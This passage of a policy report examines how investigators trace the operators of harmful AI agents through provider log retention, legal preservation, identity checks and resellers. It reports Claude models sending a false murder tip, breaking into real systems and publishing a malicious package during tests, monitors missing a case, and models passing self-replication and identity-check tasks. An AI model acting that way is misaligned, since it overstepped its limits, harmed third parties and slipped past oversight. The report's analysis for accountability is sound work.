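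For Anthropic's most capable models, 30 days is the minimum retention period. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November 2026. For its other models, Anthropic tells developers that it doesn't keep conversation content by default. This seems inconsistent with a 30-day deletion schedule, so investigators may not have the full 30 days.

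| Company | Record | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most models by API | Prompts and responses | 30 days at most |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and responses | 30 days at least |
| Anthropic, flagged sessions | Prompts and responses | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI, by API | Abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| AWS | Control panel activity that the customer can look up | 90 days |
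| Google Cloud | Administrators' activity | 400 days |
| GitHub | An organisation's audit log | 180 days, but 7 days for code transfers |
| US bank | Customer's identifying details | 5 years after the account closes |

The retention periods for AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub apply to logs that customers can see. The companies may keep their own copies for longer, but they publish little about this.

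Some customers also choose to have the provider store their conversations. OpenAI has a feature that saves an agent's conversations until the customer deletes them. Anthropic keeps the Claude Code transcripts in its compliance service for six years by default. These records mainly help a business investigate its own staff or agents, since a fraudster can delete conversations or never save them.

#### Zero data retention

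Under zero data retention, which customers must apply for, a provider discards prompts and responses as soon as it has answered the request. OpenAI still keeps its audit logs of users and API keys, and Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

If the account belongs to a business with many users of its own, the prompts survive only if the business saved them.

Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected customers to dislike the change and thought it could hurt the business, especially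 if competitors didn't follow.

### What the law requires companies to keep

The United States has no general law requiring companies to keep internet logs, so each internet company decides how long to keep the record that links a network address to a customer. A House committee approved a bill in 2011 that would have made internet companies keep this record for a year, but Congress never passed it. Phone companies, by contrast, must keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months.

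Banks have much stricter record-keeping duties. They must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and records of how they checked those details for five years after creating the records. EU money-laundering rules also generally require records to be kept for five years after the customer relationship ends. If an operator paid with an ordinary bank card, the bank's file will probably outlast every other record in the trace.

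The EU AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep automatic logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

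These logs will rarely help to trace an anonymous agent. Offering a general model through an API doesn't by itself make a company the supplier of a high-risk system, and someone running a furniture scam won't keep logs just because a regulation requires them.

### A simple model of delay

Let *D* be the time from the harm to its discovery, *L* the time from discovery until the provider receives valid legal process, and *R* the retention period. A trace that needs the record succeeds only if

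*D* + *L* ≤ *R*.

Suppose the total delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, so most cases are fairly quick and a few take much longer. If a provider keeps records for *R* days, the share of cases in which the record still exists is 1 − e^(−*R*/30), and the amount of stored data grows in proportion to *R*.

| Retention | Cases in time | Data stored, compared with 7 days |
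|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 1 |
| 30 days | 63% | 4.3 times |
| 90 days | 95% | 13 times |
| 180 days | 99.8% | 26 times |

Keeping records for 90 days instead of 30 triples the amount of data stored and preserves the records needed to trace another 32% of cases. Extending retention from 90 days to 180 doubles the data but adds less than 5% of cases. Nearly all of the extra data belongs to people who have done nothing wrong.

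The exponential distribution probably understates how often long delays occur. If half of the cases have an average delay of 5 days, because the victim notices at once, and the other half average 55, the overall average is still 30 days. But 180 days of retention then misses 1.9% of cases, nearly eight times as many as before.

When a trace needs several records in turn, the last one has to survive all the earlier requests as well.

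#### What a preservation request changes

The police can send a preservation request, which stops the provider from deleting records, before they have a subpoena or warrant. This removes most of *L*, leaving only the time needed to find the right account and send the request. If finding the account takes 10 of the 30 days on average and the police send the request immediately, the average delay falls to about 10 days. With 30 days of retention, the share of cases in which the police reach the provider in time rises from 63% to 95%.

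That helps as much as tripling the retention period to 90 days, but the provider has to keep extra data on only one account. Faster preservation is therefore a much better first step than longer retention. However, it doesn't change *D* or help a private victim, whose letter the provider can ignore.

### How long discovery has taken

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the two companies matched their evidence about a week after the attack, well within 30 days, but other cases took much longer.

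On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

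If an ordinary API customer's agent had sent the tip, Anthropic would normally have deleted the prompts by 17 August, 51 days before the police heard about it. The police had the evidence throughout, but they had no reason to look at it.

The delays were even longer in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems because a test environment had internet access by mistake. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found all three cases the next day. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

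In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no other cases as serious. If Anthropic had kept logs for only 180 days, it would have missed the January case.

In one of the earlier cases, Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it. An outsider tracing the account that published it would have found a free, disposable email address.

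The Philadelphia tip and the test incidents are good evidence that discovery can take months, but not that an outside investigator could have traced them. Anthropic was both operator and provider, and it disclosed these cases from its own records. It could read its transcripts without legal process, and its usual deletion schedule for customers hadn't removed them.

An average of 30 days may also be too low, because researchers can only measure the delay in cases that somebody eventually discovers. If the logs expire first, the case may never enter the figures.

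### When a court made OpenAI keep everything

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place.

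OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The company still had to retain the data it had already saved and keep saving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. Prompts from an agent that did harm in June 2025 may therefore have survived well past the usual 30 days, though OpenAI says it restricted this data to legal uses.

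The publishers also wanted 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed searching the sample and handing over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% were unrelated to the case. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and account numbers helps protect privacy, but users may still be identifiable from what they say about themselves.

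The sample predated the preservation order, so these were mostly chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. Their users weren't suspected of anything. A serious drawback of keeping prompts for longer is that logs kept to catch wrongdoers are also available to anyone who can persuade a judge that the logs are relevant to their lawsuit.

### European limits on blanket retention

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications, but not the content, for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland* because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to serious crime. In 2016 the Court ruled that member states couldn't impose such general retention either.

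A German law required companies to keep location data for four weeks and most other communications data for ten. In 2022 the Court held that this was still general retention and was unlawful despite the shorter periods.

The Court has been more lenient about network addresses. In 2020 it allowed countries to require companies to keep the addresses everyone connects from, for a limited time, to fight serious crime. In 2024, in a case about online piracy in France, it allowed this for ordinary offences too. The companies must keep the addresses strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can use them to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

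These rulings concern telecoms companies, but they suggest that the Court would also strike down a law requiring model providers to keep everyone's prompts. The 2006 directive did not cover the content of communications, which the Court counted in its favour, but the Court still struck it down. A law requiring providers to keep account details and login addresses would be much more likely to survive. When a provider keeps logs by choice, EU data protection law requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs for its stated purpose.

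The European Commission has been considering new EU-wide retention rules since June 2025, when it included them in a plan for police access to data. Germany's justice ministry drafted a narrower law in December 2025, which would make internet companies keep records of IP address assignments for three months. In the simple delay model, three months is enough for 95% of cases.

### Designs between deleting and keeping everything

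A provider could keep identifiers for longer than content. For example, it might delete prompts after 30 days but keep the account, API key, time and size of each call for a year. An investigator who finds an API key on a server could still get the customer's name, and could compare the times of an agent's posts with the times of its calls. They couldn't search for a passage of text or learn what the operator had asked for. This is probably the best trade-off among the designs here, because the records are small, can identify the customer, and reveal far less than prompts do.

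Keeping hashes would preserve some ability to search for text. The provider would have to hash short overlapping passages, such as every run of eight words, because an outsider never has the whole prompt to match. It would then compare these hashes with hashes of the agent's published text. Storing all of them could take more space than the text itself, so the provider might keep one in fifty. For the 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, that would leave about 22 hashes to match. A planted code appears in only eight of the passages, so there is about a 15% chance that the provider would keep a hash of any of them.

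Hashes can't show what the operator told the agent unless the investigator already has the words, and a hash won't match if the text has been reworded. Hashes also aren't fully private, because anyone who obtains them can guess a phrase, hash it and look for a match, which is easy for something like a phone number. Hashing with a secret key would stop outsiders from doing this, but the provider could still check whether any customer had typed a particular phrase, and a court could order it to.

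Anthropic already keeps flagged sessions for longer than others. Under the simple delay model, a provider that kept flagged sessions for two years and everything else for 30 days would have records in about 82% of cases if its classifiers caught half of all harmful sessions. But a classifier could easily miss an agent that writes polite, manipulative emails. New monitors that Anthropic tested on the transcripts of its test incidents missed the malicious package case because Claude's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. False alarms also mean that innocent customers' prompts are kept for two years.

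#### Who holds the key

Providers have started to let customers hold the logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores them in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and sends any warnings to the customer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November and that its warnings contain no prompts or responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations.

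OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert but not the content. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can choose to share more.

Both systems should work well if a customer's agent gets out of control or a thief uses the customer's API key, because the customer wants to know what happened. They are much weaker if the customer is the wrongdoer, because the customer controls the storage and can delete the evidence. The police could demand the logs from the company that stores them, but might get only encrypted files.

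A provider could instead split the key between itself and an independent body, so that neither could read the logs alone. With a separate key for each account, the two could unlock a suspect's full prompts months later without exposing anyone else's. But they would need to know the account first, because searching everyone's logs for a planted phrase would require unlocking them all. Splitting the key would also protect the logs from a thief who broke into only one of the organisations. It would offer less protection in a case like the Times lawsuit, where a judge could order both to cooperate.

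## Identity checks for customers of computing power and models

A provider may keep an account's records for years without having the customer's real name. In the furniture fraud, the cloud host had only the false name the operator had typed, while the bank had the real one because US law required it to check. Since 2021, officials and researchers have proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. Some AI companies have also started to check customers' identity documents, though no general US law requires this.

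### What a check involves

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made US banks keep records that investigators could use, and in 2001 the PATRIOT Act added the duty to identify new customers. A full programme has five parts:

1. The company collects details such as a name, an address and a date of birth.
2. It verifies them against a document or another source. Online, the customer usually photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces.
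3. It screens the customer against lists, such as lists of people under sanctions.
4. It monitors the account for activity that doesn't fit what it knows about the customer.
5. It keeps the records for a set period.

Verification and record-keeping help most in tracing an agent. Screening finds only people who are already on a list, and few people who run furniture scams are on one. Monitoring works less well for cloud hosts than for banks, because a bank can see the amount and recipient of every payment, while a host can see that a customer has rented a machine but usually not what the machine is doing.

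### The Commerce Department's cloud rule

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers briefly and moved on before investigators could get the records.

The Department of Commerce published its proposal three years later, in January 2024. It stated that one purpose was to make it easier to answer law enforcement requests for customer records, so tracing was one of the proposal's original aims.

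The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the details. The proposal applied to any US person or company offering "infrastructure as a service", which means computers, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their own choosing. Each provider would have needed a written programme for working out which customers were foreign and verifying their identities. The minimum list of information to collect was:

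- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the network addresses used to access or manage the account

This is close to the subscriber information that police can already get with a subpoena. The rule would mainly have made it more likely that the records existed and were accurate.

Foreign companies that resell US cloud services would have had to run the same checks. Commerce could not punish them directly under the proposal, so it made US providers responsible and expected them to drop resellers that didn't comply. Providers would also have had to certify their programmes every year and report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. A provider with good defences against abuse could have applied for an exemption. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater,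 and a wilful violation could lead to a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

A separate part of the proposal, which came from an order President Biden signed in October 2023, dealt with AI. If a provider knew that a transaction with a foreign customer could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks, it would have had to report the training run and the customer's details to Commerce.

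#### Who would have escaped it

The identity checks would have applied to purchases of any size, so they would have covered a foreign scammer renting the cheapest server available, but they would not have covered Americans. If the operator in the furniture fraud was a US citizen, the host could have accepted the false name as before. A foreign operator could also have claimed to be American, and the proposal largely left each provider to decide how to tell whether a customer was foreign.

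A company that only sells access to a model through an API would probably have had no duties either, because its customers send and receive text but can't install software on its machines. So the rule might have improved records of the server an agent runs on, but not of the account it uses to access a model.

Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that the checks would be expensive, especially for small hosts, and would drive foreign customers to competitors outside the United States. They also argued that serious criminals would pass the checks with stolen identities. The Commerce Department believed that many providers already did much of what it proposed, and asked for evidence on costs. The objection about stolen identities is correct for people who plan ahead, but many operators don't, and some don't know that their agents are doing anything wrong.

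Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. His own 2021 order apparently remains in force, but Commerce doesn't seem to have issued a final rule as of December 2026. US cloud hosts still have no general duty to find out who their customers are.

### Why a training threshold misses a harmful agent

The research behind these proposals was mostly about who builds powerful models. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed KYC checks for customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading model. They pointed out that a cloud company can withdraw access at any time, but a chip seller can't take back a chip it has sold. They wanted the threshold set high so that the scheme would affect very few customers.

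Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could secure AI systems, keep records for regulators, verify what customers were doing and enforce rules against them. This approach suits training, which uses a huge number of chips for months and is therefore hard to hide from the company that owns them.

An agent needs far less. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the reports on training runs. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. Suppose an agent runs on a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, and gets through 100 million tokens in a few days of work:

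2 × 10¹¹ operations per token × 10⁸ tokens = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is one five-millionth of the threshold. An operator who rented a single high-end AI chip and ran a model on it day and night would take about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶.

Most operators wouldn't rent an AI chip. If the agent calls a hosted model, its own server only has to run the harness, and a very cheap machine can do that. The model provider does the heavy computing, and its account with its cloud host contains no information about the operator.

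Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this. A threshold low enough to cover the agent in this example would also cover a student fine-tuning a small model over a weekend, which would leave little reason to exempt anyone.

### Export rules and the bills of 2026

The US government has done more about the related problem of Chinese companies renting advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy. Export law generally didn't stop them. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the law controls the movement of chips, so a data centre in Southeast Asia could buy the chips legally and sell a Chinese company access over the internet. According to the research company Kharon, the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that some such services might need a licence, but only if the seller knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

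Two rules in 2026 went further, and both depend on someone knowing who the customers are. In January, the Commerce Department said it would consider applications to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to buyers in China. The exporter must describe the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out prohibited remote users, such as military ones, and list any planned remote users with ties to eight places, including China, Russia and Iran (Federal Register, 2026). A data centre in China that wants these chips therefore has to show how it checks its remote customers, while a host in Virginia can rent an ordinary server to someone who gives a false name.

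The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips in a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day wait.

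Congress may add a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, Caixin Global (2026) reports. It would let Commerce regulate remote access itself. The bill's Senate sponsors argued that Commerce had no power to do this, though the November rule seems to avoid the problem by regulating the chips in the data centre. The bill specifies no identity checks and would leave the details to Commerce. But Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, expects that cloud companies would have to verify customers to comply, and the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) wants Commerce to make KYC controls compulsory. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS objects that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

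By early December, supporters were trying to attach several chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the measures. The package includes language on remote access, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

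These rules would do little to help someone trace a scam agent. They concern which country a company belongs to and how many advanced chips it uses, neither of which is relevant to an agent on a cheap server. They might help indirectly, because a host that has to work out which of its customers are foreign may decide that the simplest way is to check everyone's documents.

### Checks that AI companies already run

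In April 2025, OpenAI started checking the organisations that use its API, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. It now has one check for businesses and another for individuals, and may require either or both, depending on the product. Businesses must provide their legal name, registered or operating address, official documents and sometimes a tax or registration number. Individuals must provide an original government ID and sometimes a selfie.

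OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This limit could be useful against repeat offenders, because someone who loses a verified account can't verify another with the same passport. It is also awkward for honest people, such as a consultant who sets up accounts for two clients.

OpenAI's identity check doesn't cover everyone who uses an account. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the company was verifying organisations, not individual users. If an employee's agent harasses someone, an investigator may get the name of the manager who submitted a driving licence for the check instead of the employee's name.

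#### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI has stricter requirements for hacking-related use. Its Daybreak programme gives approved customers versions of its models that refuse fewer security requests. Individuals must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and set up two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device that thieves can't copy over the internet. The other can be a passkey, a login credential that a phone, computer or password manager can store. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. Organisations go through a separate process.

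These requirements should make Daybreak accounts better evidence in a trace. Someone with only a stolen password might be able to log in to an ordinary account, but probably not to a Daybreak account. API calls are still a weak point because they use an ordinary API key. For its most sensitive model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires customers to register the network addresses their calls come from, so a stolen key shouldn't work from the thief's own machine.

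Customers also have a financial reason to be careful. In a contract addendum, OpenAI requires most of them to cover the cost of third-party claims if someone misuses their Daybreak credentials.

OpenAI found a technical fault in this programme's verification process, withdrew access from the individual accounts affected, and asked those people to apply again.

Checks like these suit a capability that few people need. The customers are mostly professionals who can prove what they do, and one bad customer could do a lot of harm. An agent that writes insulting blog posts or messages furniture sellers would not need Daybreak.

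#### Checks on flagged users

Anthropic checks the identity of some users of its Claude chatbot. Its privacy policy of 8 July 2026 allows it to ask for a government ID and a selfie photo or video, and adds facial geometry templates to the data it may collect, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists when users may be asked to verify their identity, which includes when they open certain features, during routine checks, and for other safety and legal purposes.

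A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal, but doesn't keep copies. Anthropic says it will share the data in response to valid legal process. Police who served an order on Anthropic could therefore get a photograph of the account holder, which is much more than most providers have.

According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July policy applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, not to the API or business plans. It therefore doesn't cover the usual way of running an agent, though a hobbyist can run one through Claude Code on a personal subscription.

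#### When a company had to know its users' nationality

A model provider may know little about its customers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch the models off for every customer to comply.

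eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that the company couldn't separate its users by nationality in real time. Anthropic's own statement doesn't give this reason, but it is hard to think of another one. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026).

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Ordinary identity checks wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic and OpenAI both accept driving licences, which foreigners living in the United States can have. To satisfy an order like this, a company would have to demand a passport or similar document from every user, and millions of Americans don't have a passport.

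### Real-name rules in China

China already requires the kind of identity checks that US lawmakers are only discussing. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to get a user's real identity before letting them publish information or send messages. In January 2023, separate rules extended this to services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify each user by phone number, identity card number or a similar method, and can't let unverified users publish anything.

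A phone number is often enough to identify a customer because it is linked to an identity document. Chinese phone companies must check the identity of anyone who registers a SIM card, and since December 2019 they have also had to scan the person's face. An AI company that has the customer's phone number doesn't need to see the identity card, and the police can get the name from the phone company.

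The April 2023 draft of China's rules on generative AI would have required users of all such services to give their real names. The final version instead requires providers to sign a service agreement with registered users. The change probably matters little, because older real-name rules still cover many of the same services.

China's real-name rules have had mixed results. Chinese police reported solving about 437,000 phone and internet fraud cases in 2023, which suggests that real names help police find people but that registration hasn't deterred fraudsters. Many fraudsters operate from abroad or use SIM cards registered to others. The rules also don't apply to an operator in another country who downloads a Chinese model and runs it there without an account.

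### How well identity checks work

Banks have run these checks long enough to produce some evidence, and the most quoted figures are discouraging. In a 2020 article, Ronald Pol called anti-money-laundering policy possibly the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that it affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that companies spent more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recovered. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, put the annual cost of financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion in 2023.

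These figures apply only loosely to tracing. Pol measured how much money governments recovered. If a bank's file gives the police a fraudster's correct name but the money has gone, he counts nothing as recovered, even though a correct name would be a success for someone trying to find an agent's operator. Compliance costs also include much monitoring and reporting that a cloud host might not need.

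A better test is whether companies do the checks. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that provide this service. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any. Firms in rich countries did worse than firms in tax havens, even though rich countries had written most of the standards. Cloud resellers are similar businesses, often small and abroad, and the Commerce proposal would have relied on US hosts to supervise them.

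Identity checks can also accept false names. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports that financial companies filed for 2021, or 42%, involved identity in some way. Most of these involved one person impersonating another. The figures are hard to interpret because they include only cases that companies noticed, and nobody can count the impostors who got through.

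#### Whether an agent can pass a check itself

If an agent could pass identity checks by itself, its operator could open any number of verified accounts. The UK AI Security Institute tested parts of this ability in RepliBench (2025), a set of tasks that an AI model would need to complete to copy itself and keep running. The tasks included getting money and renting servers, and the institute used simulated services for the riskier ones. Models of early 2025 could rent servers and did well on many of the tasks, but struggled with know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

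That result is out of date. In December 2025, the institute reported that two leading models succeeded in more than 60% of its replication tests, which included simplified versions of KYC checks. It still doubted that the models could complete the whole sequence undetected in the real world. Models have become far more capable in the year since, so a company should not assume that its check will stop them.

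Forging a document is probably the easier part of beating an identity check. In early 2024, the news site 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's check with a fake ID image bought from a website for $15. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic insist on an original physical document and may ask for a live selfie. A live video is harder to fake than a still photograph, but image and video generators keep improving. An operator could also pay somebody else to take the check.

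If agents learn to pass document checks, the checks will lose much of their value as proof that a human opened the account. They might still produce some evidence, because the agent has to submit its forgery from some device and network address. A provider that later finds the same face or document template in many accounts can also link those accounts.

### Three designs compared

A law or company policy could require identity checks for everyone at sign-up, only for customers above a threshold of spending or capability, or only for accounts the provider has flagged for suspicious activity.

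Suppose a model provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them run harmful agents. Each identity check costs $1.50, the price the payments company Stripe has charged, and 2% of honest customers can't pass. 5% of accounts cross the threshold, and accounts running harmful agents are no more likely than others to cross it. The provider's classifiers flag 0.5% of accounts, including half of the harmful ones. All of these numbers except the price are illustrative.

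| | Everyone at sign-up | Above a threshold | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the checks | $1.5 million | $75,000 | $7,500 |
| Honest customers who can't pass | About 20,000 | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Harmful accounts that face a check | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| When the provider gets the name | Before the harm | Usually before | After the harm starts, if ever |

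Checking a customer's identity after a flag is a weak way to trace who runs an agent, as the last row shows, although it is by far the cheapest option, bothers few people and still reaches half of the harmful accounts. Someone running a scam who gets a request for their passport can close the page and never log in again. The provider can suspend the account, which stops the agent for a while, but it learns nothing new about who ran it.

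People who comply when a provider flags their account and asks for identification are mostly honest, including some whose agents have gone wrong without their knowledge. The provider could usually have reached them by email. The check therefore helps the provider decide whether to restore an account, but does little to help it find the owner.

Checking every customer's identity at sign-up gives the best records. Operators have to identify themselves before there is any harm to investigate, and careless or well-meaning ones will do so. If MJ Rathbun's operator had verified their identity with each model provider, any provider that could match the attack to an account would have had a verified name.

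A large provider could easily afford the $1.5 million, though a $1.50 check might use up most of a small host's profit from a cheap server. The bigger problem is that 20,000 people would fail the check. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have the wrong kind, such as the digital or temporary paper driving licences that OpenAI rejects, or live somewhere that the company doesn't support. The provider would also hold a million sets of identity records, which would create risks to privacy and free speech.

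How well a threshold works depends on what it measures. A capability threshold makes sense for hacking because a more capable model does more damage, and Daybreak roughly follows this design. It does nothing about harassment or simple fraud, because older or cheaper models can do both. A spending threshold is worse. One agent doesn't cost much to run, and an operator who switches between several providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, may stay below the limit at all of them. The customers who cross it are largely established businesses that are already easy to identify.

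The table also overstates what any of these designs would add, because police or a plaintiff can already trace many accounts through the customer's card to a bank's identification file. For those accounts, an ID check by the provider would save them a subpoena and perhaps a few weeks. The main gain would come from accounts that can't be traced this way, such as free accounts and those paid for with a gift card.

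A provider could therefore let customers choose how to identify themselves. Anyone who pays with a card or bank account in their own name would need no further check, while anyone who wants to pay anonymously or use the API for free would have to show an identity document before running an agent through it. If 10% of customers fell into the second group, the provider in the example would need 100,000 checks instead of a million, and about 2,000 honest people would fail instead of 20,000. People who lack either a bank account or a suitable identity card could still get access by using the other.

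Checking a customer's name against a payment card can fail if the card is stolen, because the thief can type in the cardholder's name. The provider could ask the bank to confirm the payment through the cardholder's phone, which European rules require for many online purchases. Most US card payments don't include this step, so a US provider that added it would probably lose some honest customers who gave up halfway through.

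## When the account holder is not the operator

When someone pays with a stolen card, the provider has an accurate record of the card's owner, not the thief. Similarly, later in a trace, a provider can search its logs correctly, find the right account and name a holder who had nothing to do with the agent. The table lists the main ways this happens and where an investigator could look next.

| Problem | Whom the model provider's record names | What else survives, and who holds it |
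|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | The key's owner | Network addresses of the calls (model provider); signs of the theft (owner) |
| Reseller or gateway | The reseller | Customer's account, payments and perhaps prompts (reseller) |
| False identity | Nobody real | Login addresses and device data (model provider); payment trail (card company or bank) |
| Borrowed identity | The person who lent or lost it | The same records, and whatever that person remembers |
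| Hijacked agent | The agent's usual operator or their supplier | The text that misled the agent (model provider); who posted it (website) |
| Work split among providers | Possibly the operator, several times | Part of the activity (each provider); perhaps all of it (the agent's own machine) |
| Model on the operator's own machine | Nobody | Traces of the agent's actions (platforms, hosts, internet companies); prompts (the machine itself) |

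### Stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Criminals who steal an API key can sell it or run their own work at its owner's expense.

A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, spreading the work over several of them so that it blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money for it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's records for that key would have led to a victim, as Microsoft's did in the Storm-2139 case.

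The owner can still help. If their software always calls the model from one data centre, calls from elsewhere should stand out. Their own logs may also show when the key leaked. But an investigator has to move fast, because three weeks of misuse would use up most of Anthropic's usual 30-day retention period.

### Resellers and gateways

A gateway takes requests from many customers and forwards them to models through its own accounts. Many gateways are legitimate businesses that let customers switch easily between models. To trace an agent through a gateway, investigators must also request the gateway's customer records. What they learn depends on what information the gateway asked its customers for, because the identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed for cloud resellers probably wouldn't have applied to the gateway.

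Other resellers exist to get around the providers' rules. They open accounts in bulk with false names and stolen cards, and sell access to people the provider has banned or doesn't serve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

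The companies wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, which is a different problem from harmful agents. The figures still indicate how many false accounts a provider can have, though they come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

The September figures are larger. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single account's log could contain requests from several unrelated companies.

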